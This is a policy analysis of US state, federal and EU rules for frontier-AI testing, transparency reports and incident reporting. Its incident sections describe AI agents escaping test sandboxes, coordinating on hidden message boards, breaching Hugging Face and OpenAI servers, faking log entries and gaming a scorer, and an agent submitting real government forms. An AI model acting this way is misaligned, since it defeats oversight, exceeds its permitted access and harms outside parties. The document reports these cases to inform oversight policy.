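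In the United States, the guidance is voluntary and arriving in pieces. NIST's January draft on automated benchmarks covers setting objectives, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated tests cannot meet every objective. An August draft takes a looser approach and gives organizations a method for building their own evaluations instead of one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). On November 24, NIST published a draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.)

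Much of this work comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name appears on *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA for handling incidents during training and testing.

The international network's guidance is more practical than NIST's January announcement, but it covers only automated tests, mainly of capability. It doesn't cover red-teaming, uplift trials, propensity tests or most of the special problems of agent tasks, though it refers readers to a METR protocol for agent tasks and to suggestions from the research organization RAND for uplift trials. So official guidance is most detailed for question sets, which are the weakest evidence about catastrophic risk. NIST's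 uplift draft is the main sign that this is changing.

Companies write their own guidance through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its guidance on capability assessments describes practices its members have developed and lets each company choose among them. The forum also helped fund the biology trial and had a seat on the trial's advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design. The people who write industry guidance have the advantage of having run the tests on the newest models, but they also have an interest in not setting a standard that their own company would fail.

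### Prescribe the method or the aim?

A law or agency rule could prescribe the method, for example by requiring developers to run a specific set of 400 questions once a quarter with a fixed prompt and budget. Companies' scores would then be comparable, and a regulator could prove a violation by showing that a developer had skipped a step. But the method would become outdated as quickly as any fixed score. Developers could tune their models to it, deliberately or not, and a company that knew of a better test would have no reason to run it.

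Experts don't yet agree on what a good method should contain, either. On the last day for comments on NIST's January draft, Princeton researchers submitted *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Drawing on their work on the reliability of AI agents, they argued that accuracy alone is not enough. A model that completes a task every time differs greatly from one that succeeds on one try in three, even if both eventually complete it. An agency that had made the January draft mandatory would already have been revising it.

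Prescribing the aim avoids these problems. A rule could require that a developer try at least as hard as a well-funded attacker would. That requirement would still make sense in five years, and the developer could meet it with whatever tools were then best. But it would be hard to enforce. If a company spent two weeks on elicitation and the attorney general thought it should have spent six, each side would bring its own expert, and a judge with no background in AI would have to choose between them. The company would probably win most of those cases, because it knows far more about its own model.

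Requiring developers to disclose their test setup would avoid much of this difficulty. A rule can state the aim in general terms and require the developer to publish specific facts: the model version, the tools, the budget, the number of tasks and attempts, the status of the safeguards, and how often the model mentioned a test. These requirements would still apply after a benchmark goes out of date, and a missing figure is easy to prove in court. The developer would still choose how to test, but any rival or researcher who read the report could see a weak choice.

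The agency could add one short common test with a fixed setup and update it on the same schedule as its cut-offs. Each developer would report two scores, one from the standard setup and one from the best setup it had found. Officials would use the standard score to compare companies and apply the cut-off to the higher score, since a capable attacker might reach it. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 100 percent with another, so it would exceed an 80 percent cut-off.

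This does give a developer a reason not to look for a better setup, because a higher score could bring more duties. Having to publish the budget makes it harder to do very little without anyone noticing. A rule could also set a minimum, such as requiring the company to spend at least as much on elicitation as it spends preparing the model for its own public benchmark results. Companies already work hard to get the best possible scores on those benchmarks because high scores there are good news for them.

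## Fixing what a report contains and when it is due

An outsider can use a published test setup to judge how hard a developer tested, but not to learn what danger the developer had in mind, what it decided after seeing the scores, or whether anyone else checked the scores. State law requires some of this information, but so loosely that two sentences might be enough to comply.

### A two-sentence summary, rewritten

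An invented company releases a system called Model X with this summary of its biology assessment:

> The company assessed Model X for catastrophic biological risk under its frontier AI framework. No significant risk was found.

A reviewer can't check this summary because it leaves out who did the testing, which version they tested, what sort of attacker they imagined and how much risk would have counted as significant. It would also be hard to challenge in court. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a company can defend many readings of "significant".

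Here is the same assessment as a claim with evidence:

> The company tested the September 14 version of Model X to see whether it could help a science graduate make a known pathogen. Testers turned the safeguards off, gave the model web search and asked it 385 unpublished laboratory troubleshooting questions. The model answered 185 correctly at a budget of $100 a question (48 percent; 95 percent range 43 to 53), below the company's trigger of 55 percent. It scored 46 percent at $10 a question and 41 percent at $1. The company ran no trial with human participants. With safeguards on, attackers got dangerous answers in 6 of 300 attempts. The release committee approved the model on September 28, on condition that the company repeat the test after any further training. An outside biosecurity firm put 60 of the questions to the release version, which answered 28 correctly (47 percent).

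A reviewer can challenge this version. The score was still rising when the testers stopped, and two more points would put the top of the range at the trigger, so the reviewer might ask for a run at $1,000 a question. The outside check is imprecise, because 28 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35 to 59 percent. If the filter fails 2 percent of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87 percent chance of getting through. The company may have good answers to all of this. It would already have most of the figures in its logs, so writing the longer version would take very little extra work.

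### What the laws ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes the EU's version of this document, the model report. Georgetown University's CSET calls the code's safety chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The table compares the model report with the transparency report that California and New York require of large developers.

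| Item | What a reviewer needs | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The version tested and the version released | Release date, languages, output types, intended uses | Each version on offer or in use, and how their safeguards differ |
| Threat | Who might do what, and with what harm | A summary of the catastrophic-risk assessment | Risk scenarios and an estimate of each risk |
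| Test and setup | Tasks, tools, budget, safeguards on or off | No requirement | How the company ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities |
| Results | Scores with their uncertainty | A summary of the results | All relevant results, with sample inputs and outputs |
| Safeguards | What they block and how often they fail | Only as "other steps" under the framework | A comparison of the risk with and without them |
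| Decision | Who approved release, and on what conditions | No requirement | Why the company accepts the risk, and what would undermine that judgment |
| Outside check | Who checked what, and what they found | How far outside evaluators took part | Their reports where available, or the reason for having none |

The state column contains little detail, partly because lawmakers chose to require less. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the changes lawmakers made to SB 53 before passing it. The act encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but it sets no penalty for a bare summary.

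The most useful European requirement is probably that companies state what would undermine the decision. A company that writes "this conclusion assumes the model has no access to laboratory robots" tells the AI Office what to watch for. The requirement to provide at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation is also good, but the minimum is low, though the office can request more. If a model behaves badly in one run out of ten, five samples have only a 41 percent chance of including such a run, compared with 99 percent for fifty samples.

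### Who sees which part

The whole rewritten summary could be made public. Readers would learn that the filter sometimes fails, which attackers could find out for themselves, but not how to beat it. The transcripts of the six successful attacks should go only to the agency, along with a sample of the test questions and the details of how the filter works. Attackers could use the transcripts as instructions until the company fixed the filter.

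Some evidence has to be classified, such as results on the NSA's secret cyber benchmark or intelligence about groups trying to obtain a pathogen. Few state employees hold the clearances to read it, so it would go only to federal officials. The public version of the report can still state that a classified part exists and which conclusion depends on it.

SB 53 lets a company redact only what is "necessary" to protect trade secrets or security or to comply with other laws, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amended RAISE Act, allows redactions for the same reasons. Under both acts, the company decides what is necessary and must keep the unredacted text, but neither act expressly gives any official the right to read it. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

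Companies may rarely need to redact anything, because both acts ask for a summary of the assessments, and a developer can leave an awkward result out of a summary. A developer must describe and justify a redaction, but doesn't have to disclose an omission unless it makes the summary misleading. A fixed list of fields would prevent undisclosed omissions by requiring the company to fill in each field or give its reason for withholding the answer.

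The EU handles confidentiality by setting separate disclosure rules for regulators and the public. Under the code, the AI Office gets the model report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets a shortened version, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. European officials therefore see much more than California's, though the public could see less than it does in California.

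California and New York also differ over who can see the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. California limits access within its Office of Emergency Services to staff with "a specific need to know". It expressly lets the office forward incident reports to other parts of government but has no such provision for the summaries, so the attorney general, the only official who can sue, might never see one. New York lets its office forward both kinds of document and tells it to consider sending them to the attorney general.

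There are good reasons for confidentiality. The California Legislature found that publishing these documents "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Companies are also likely to be franker about a weakness if a rival or a plaintiff's lawyer won't read about it. But trade-secret claims deserve more suspicion than safety claims. A training recipe is valuable to rivals, but the number of questions in a test, the budget for each one and the score reveal little about how to build the model. A company that withholds those details is mostly protecting itself from criticism.

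Full test logs are the hardest material to share because they can contain dangerous instructions, customer data and clues about training. Officials could read them at the developer's office without taking copies, which reduces the chance of a leak but makes it hard to rerun the analysis. An easier safeguard is for the company to publish a cryptographic hash of the unredacted report, a short string of characters calculated from the file. A court or agency that obtains the file years later can recalculate the string and detect any change.

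### When to ask

Before training, a developer can report only its plans: the size of the run, the expected dates, and how it will protect the weights. The EU's notification duty works roughly this way. An early notice needs only a page or two. It gives an agency time to find the right experts, but it also reveals commercial plans, which often change.

A report before internal use covers a risk that release-day reports miss. A model can damage a company's systems, or thieves can steal it, months before any customer sees it. The objection is that research models change every week, and a full report on each would stop the work. SB 53 offers a partial answer by requiring a company's framework to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". But the act doesn't define "extensively" or require the company to notify anyone of the decision.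 A one-page notice at that point would take little work, and the company could send the test results later.

The evidence is most complete just before release. California and New York accept a report published at the same time as the model, so outsiders cannot raise problems before release. Requiring the report two weeks earlier would help only if someone were assigned to read it.

The due date also depends on what counts as release. Both acts say "deploy", which covers letting any outside party use, change or copy a model, or build it into other software. If a company gives a model to ten banks to protect their networks, the report is due then, even if the public launch is months away. Giving it to outside testers does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Neither act settles whether a long "evaluation" by a paying customer counts.

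Reports due at fixed intervals cover changes that happen without a launch. But most of these reports will contain little new information, and busy officials may stop reading them closely.

### California's three-monthly summaries

California applies the fixed-interval approach to internal use, with summaries every three months unless the developer picks another reasonable schedule.

How often developers report determines whether the state learns about a model in time. If a company uses a model internally for four months before release, at least one due date must fall in that period when reports are due every three months, but the chance is only one in three when they are due once a year and the timing is random. The company could also choose a reporting date just after its usual launch season. To stop that, California's office would have to argue that the schedule was unreasonable, which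 in practice would mean persuading the attorney general to sue.

A second gap is that SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of the risk, so a company that hasn't finished an assessment by the due date arguably has nothing to summarize. The company must describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and it can be penalized for breaking that framework, but it also sets the framework's timetable. An agency should ask for a short statement even when no assessment exists, naming the models in internal use and the date the company expects to assess them.

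SB 53 doesn't list what these summaries must contain. A useful summary would differ from a release report, because the main worry is what the model can access inside the company. It would cover whether the model can change the company's code or the systems used to monitor the model, how long it works without a human check, what share of its actions someone reviews, and what it has done that staff did not want.

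### When an update counts as a new model

A "substantially modified" model needs a new transparency report, but neither California nor New York defines the phrase. Instead, each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model qualifies. This makes the developer's rule public and enforceable, but lets the developer choose what the rule is. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework, so they don't have to publish a rule.

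A rule based on extra training compute is the easiest to apply, but it misses changes that involve no training, such as loosening a filter, connecting a model to new tools or letting it work ten times as long. A rule based on test scores measures the danger more directly, but requires some testing of every model update. Under the EU code, a company must update its report if it has grounds to think that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for example after further training or the addition of tools. When the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before offering the new version for sale.

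Gradual improvement is a problem for any of these rules. If successive versions of Model X score 48, 51, 54 and 57 percent, a rule that requires a five-point rise over the previous version never applies, even though the last version is above the 55 percent trigger. If the rise is measured from the last full report, here on the 48 percent version, the rule applies to the third version. The rule needs some tolerance, because two scores on separate sets of 385 questions can differ by about 7 points by chance. Asking both versions the same questions reduces that noise considerably.

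The best rule for an agency to recommend is probably a short retest of every update, with a new report if the score has risen materially since the last full report or if the company has weakened a safeguard.

### One model, four governments

The timeline below follows Model X from training to its second update. Its developer is a large company that operates in all three states, sells in Europe and has signed the EU code. The company sends internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter.

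| Date | Event | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | Training begins, with 3 × 10^26 operations planned | Nothing due | First notice: within two weeks of the company knowing that the model will pass 10^25 |
| June 1 | Staff start using the model | Nothing due | Nothing new |
| June 30 | End of quarter | First notice: confidential summary, if an assessment exists | Nothing new |
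| September 30 | End of quarter | Second summary | Nothing new |
| October 1 | Release | Public transparency report | Model report to the AI Office |
| December 1 | Update that changes the model's tone; scores stay the same | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| March 1, 2028 | Update with more training; the biology score rises from 48 to 57 percent | New transparency report, if the company's rule counts this as substantial | Updated model report, finished before the update goes on sale |

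The European Commission learns that the model is coming about four and a half months before any state does. If the company instead sent California one summary each December, the state would first learn of the model on October 1, along with the public, from the company's website. Federal officials might have had access to the model in September through the voluntary preview, if it met their secret threshold.

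The EU also lets a company send an interim report at release and complete it within 15 business days, if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith. After that, the company must normally update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable. Under the schedule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to request information, access models and recall them.

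### Can one report serve everyone?

A company can already meet all three states' public reporting requirements with one system card. California and New York accept a card that contains the required facts, and Illinois follows the same template. A card that also met the European standard would exceed what the states require. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) takes this approach to the framework, drawing mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53.

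Formal recognition of another government's rules is much narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a safe harbor for developers that follow federal standards at least as strict as SB 53's. SB 53 limits this safe harbor to incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services must first designate the federal rule, and the developer must declare that it will rely on it. New York has a similar provision but still requires copies of the reports. Neither act allows a federal or European document to replace the transparency report or the internal-use summary.

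The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would have gone further by treating a developer as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. It would also have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. That makes it a poor model for recognition, since a state can accept a European report without limiting lawsuits.

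The states' remaining differences, such as New York's power to add requirements, Illinois's outside audit and the deadlines after an incident, mostly concern what comes with the report. The three offices could still agree on one form for internal-use summaries, with a short annex for each state. California's office already has to set up a way to receive these summaries.

Congress could make much of this unnecessary by preempting state laws, which means overriding them with federal law. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan followed in June and would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state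 laws* (2026).

The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, dates from July 23. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework covers, leaving states their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. The narrowing won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. It changes little for safety reporting, though, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law all cover catastrophic risk.

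Senate negotiators had their own draft by September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation.

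Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that the result won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces the three state reporting laws, so a developer should prepare to comply with all of them.

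Whether any federal preemption sets a floor or a ceiling will matter more to reporting than how broad it is. A floor would set minimum contents and let New York require more. A ceiling would stop states from adding anything, so a weak federal report would be the only one required. Developers reasonably object to filing similar documents in several places, but a floor with a common form would address most of that objection.

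Besides preempting state law, the federal government could limit a state report through a contract. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If a federal testing agreement were a contract that barred the developer from disclosing the results, the developer could argue that it no longer had to summarize them for California.

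## Deciding which incidents must be reported

Developers can plan for release reports and quarterly summaries, but incidents come without warning. A law on incident reporting therefore needs a definition that a company can apply within days of noticing something unusual. The law must specify what kind of event counts, how much harm the event must cause, how closely a model must be involved, and when the time limit for reporting starts.

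### What counts as a critical safety incident

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or the theft or alteration of those weights, leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
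- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the deception category applies before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service copies a company's best model, the company doesn't have to report the theft to California until someone gets hurt, and by then the state can do very little about it. Lawmakers chose this limit when they narrowed some incident categories late in the bill's passage, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded.

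The catastrophic-risk category also leaves unclear how much harm an incident must cause to count. Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands but kills five, well short of the 50 deaths or serious injuries that the law counts as a catastrophe. The company could argue that no catastrophe occurred, while the state could argue that the risk materialized but caused less harm than it might have.

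New York and Illinois share California's definition.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). One death is enough, so the threshold is far lower than California's for a catastrophe. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticized the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

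### When the clock starts

| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

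When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a company sees strong signs of an incident on June 1 and confirms it on June 20. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident on June 20 and file on July 5. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes that state's wording, which includes "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". A company there can't extend its deadline by delaying a formal conclusion, so its report could be due on June 4.

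Short deadlines are tolerable only if the first report can be incomplete. The EU code handles this well by letting a company send only the basic facts at first. It then requires updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. California allows amended reports but doesn't require them.

California also requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. But this rule covers only events that already meet the statute's definition of a critical safety incident. If a model escapes control inside a hospital's network and hasn't yet hurt anyone, the rule doesn't apply unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the statute describes.

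### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent exploits a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in Artifactory, the service OpenAI's isolated test machines used to install software. On May 26, an agent used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who later handled the problem did not understand its significance. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, and on-call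 staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

On July 4, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board, and resumed testing. By July 8 the agents had built a new board. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these evaluations. It later estimated that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

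On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. They executed code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours, The Next Web reported. They also attacked OpenAI itself and gained administrator control of one of its research clusters on July 19.

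An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI made its involvement public on July 21.

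Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents also learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such faked entries, all small in scale, in roughly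 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

The investigation provides strong evidence about what the agents did between July 7 and 13, since the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. It provides much weaker evidence about the company, because OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The investigation therefore can't establish what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, which a reporting deadline would depend on.

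### Why California required no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about three of the four categories, since nobody died or suffered a reported injury and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

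The deception category is a closer call. The agents faked log entries and got around security checks, but Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, reported that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Mostly they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether that counts as deceiving "the frontier developer". The exception for tests probably would not help OpenAI, because it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception, and ExploitGym tests hacking. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which supports the argument that it demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. Snow's reading is defensible, but a lawyer could reasonably argue against it.

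A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That limit is reasonable when a criminal breaks into an AI company's email, but in this case the company's own models carried out the attack. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

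European Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Act probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that its incident duty applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. However, Greenblatt estimates that roughly 5 percent of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal-only research model. OpenAI has also signed the EU code, under which companies promise to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, so this voluntary promise may have applied even if the act did not.

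If all these rules had covered the attack and the reporting periods had started when OpenAI made the connection on July 20, reports would have been due on July 23 in New York, July 25 in the EU and August 4 in California. If the warnings in May and June were enough to support a reasonable belief, New York's deadline would have passed before the attack began.

### Three more events under the same definitions

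In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had asked to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed.

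Anthropic also disclosed in July that Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and by September 9 it had disclosed four such incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It found no attempt at concealment.

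| Event | State laws | EU rules | Where the wording is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Probably not reportable: no known injury | Probably not: minor effects, outside the EU | Whether the code's five-day deadline applies to a breach outside Europe |
| Visa applications | Not reportable: no injury, no known deception of the developer | Probably not: none of the listed harms | Whether misusing a public form is a breach at all |
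| Claude models in outside systems | Probably not reportable: no known injury, no concealment found | Uncertain | Whether a breach without further harm is a "serious incident", and whether the exemption for testing applies |

The last row reflects a mismatch within the EU's rules. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act's list of harms doesn't include breaches. A company could argue that it must report a breach only if it also damages property, health or rights.

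The same problem arose in Germany in the spring, when OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and posted about 18,000 messages to one another there over two months. OpenAI sent the Commission a report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that misbehavior without a concrete consequence has no obvious deadline. Outside researchers found the takeover, which shows a further weakness of any law that relies on developers to notice their own incidents. California partly addresses this by letting members of the public report too, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. But the state's emergency office only has to review reports from developers and may ignore the rest.

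### What GovAI would change

The think tank GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* on September 18. Of the paper's seven recommendations, the two that would have made the most difference in 2026 are that laws should require reports of near misses and should cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The attack on Hugging Face, the visa applications and the Claude intrusions all happened in testing, and none caused the kind of injury that state law requires for an incident to be reportable.

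*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Taken literally, that covers almost everything, so a statute needs a narrower definition. New York's first RAISE Act had one, covering incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", according to the National Law Review. That wording would quite possibly have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but lawmakers replaced it with California's definition before it took effect.

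The brief also calls for independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. METR wants them to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months but says a narrower one could supply the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

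GovAI also recommends better attribution of agents, so that a victim can find out whose agent is attacking it. Hugging Face disclosed an attack publicly without knowing whose agent was responsible. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, a sensible precaution when agents have tried to edit their own logs. It recommends that developers plan how to fix each failure, that someone check that they do, and that lessons be shared across the industry. Checking matters because, after OpenAI's first repair, agents had a new message board running almost as soon as the company had rebuilt the service. Finally, GovAI recommends testing safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

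### Too many reports

The obvious objection to near-miss reporting is the number of reports it would generate. Suppose a company runs 10 million agent tasks a month and an agent crosses a boundary in one task out of 100,000. That would produce 100 reports a month. If an official needs four hours to read and follow up each report, one company's reports would take 400 hours a month, or about two and a half full-time jobs.

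Two-tier reporting would remove most of that work. Suppose 5 of the 100 events reach a system outside the company. The company files full reports on those five and lists the other 95 in a table with a line or two on each. If reviewing the table takes ten hours, the total falls to 30 hours. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, discusses a related division between mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A voluntary lower tier would take less work, but the companies with the most to hide would probably not report anything in it.

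The table would also show trends that no single report could. One contained escape might be a fluke, but an increase from 10 escapes to 95 in a quarter suggests that a safeguard is failing or that a new model behaves differently. Counts also rise when a company monitors more closely, so an agency should ask how many tasks the company monitored and should never penalize a high count by itself.

Agencies may still be unable to sort the reports they receive by urgency. California's form is required to ask only for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. New York's asks for the same things, according to IRMI. To help officials decide which report to open first, the forms would also need to ask whether the model reached an outside system, whether the activity has stopped, and whether anyone is in danger. The agency also needs staff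 who can understand the answers.

### Reports as evidence against the company

A candid report might describe what failed, when engineers noticed and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that this would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In California, for example, the emergency office can pass a confidential incident report to other state agencies, and the attorney general enforces the law. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to advise it to file as little and as late as possible.

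*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes to protect companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This is weaker protection, because it does little for a company whose report contains evidence of wrongdoing.

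A safe harbor should protect a company's report without shielding the conduct it describes from legal challenge. Courts could refuse to admit a timely, complete report as evidence against the company that filed it, while still letting a victim or the attorney general obtain the underlying logs and emails. Hugging Face, for example, could still sue over the attack, using records from its own servers as evidence. The company would lose the protection if it filed late or left out something important. Full immunity would be bad for the public because a company could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it promptly. Nobody yet knows how much the narrower protection would increase candor at AI companies, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot seems right.

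### The federal steps of October 2026

Soon after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose model incidents "immediately" and to repair any harm without delay. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to create a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer.

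The next day, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. These define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is affected. An attack in which an outsider feeds an agent malicious instructions is not primarily a control incident, because the agencies want to separate models that misbehave on their own from models that someone has manipulated.

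The document also defines near misses as events that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It calls for companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze causes and strengthen controls before they restart a system. It sets up channels for sharing information with the three agencies.

This is much closer to what GovAI wants than any state law is. The visa applications fit the federal definition of a control incident fairly well. The Claude intrusions fit less neatly because Anthropic had told the models to attack something, so a company could argue that their actions were not "uninstructed".

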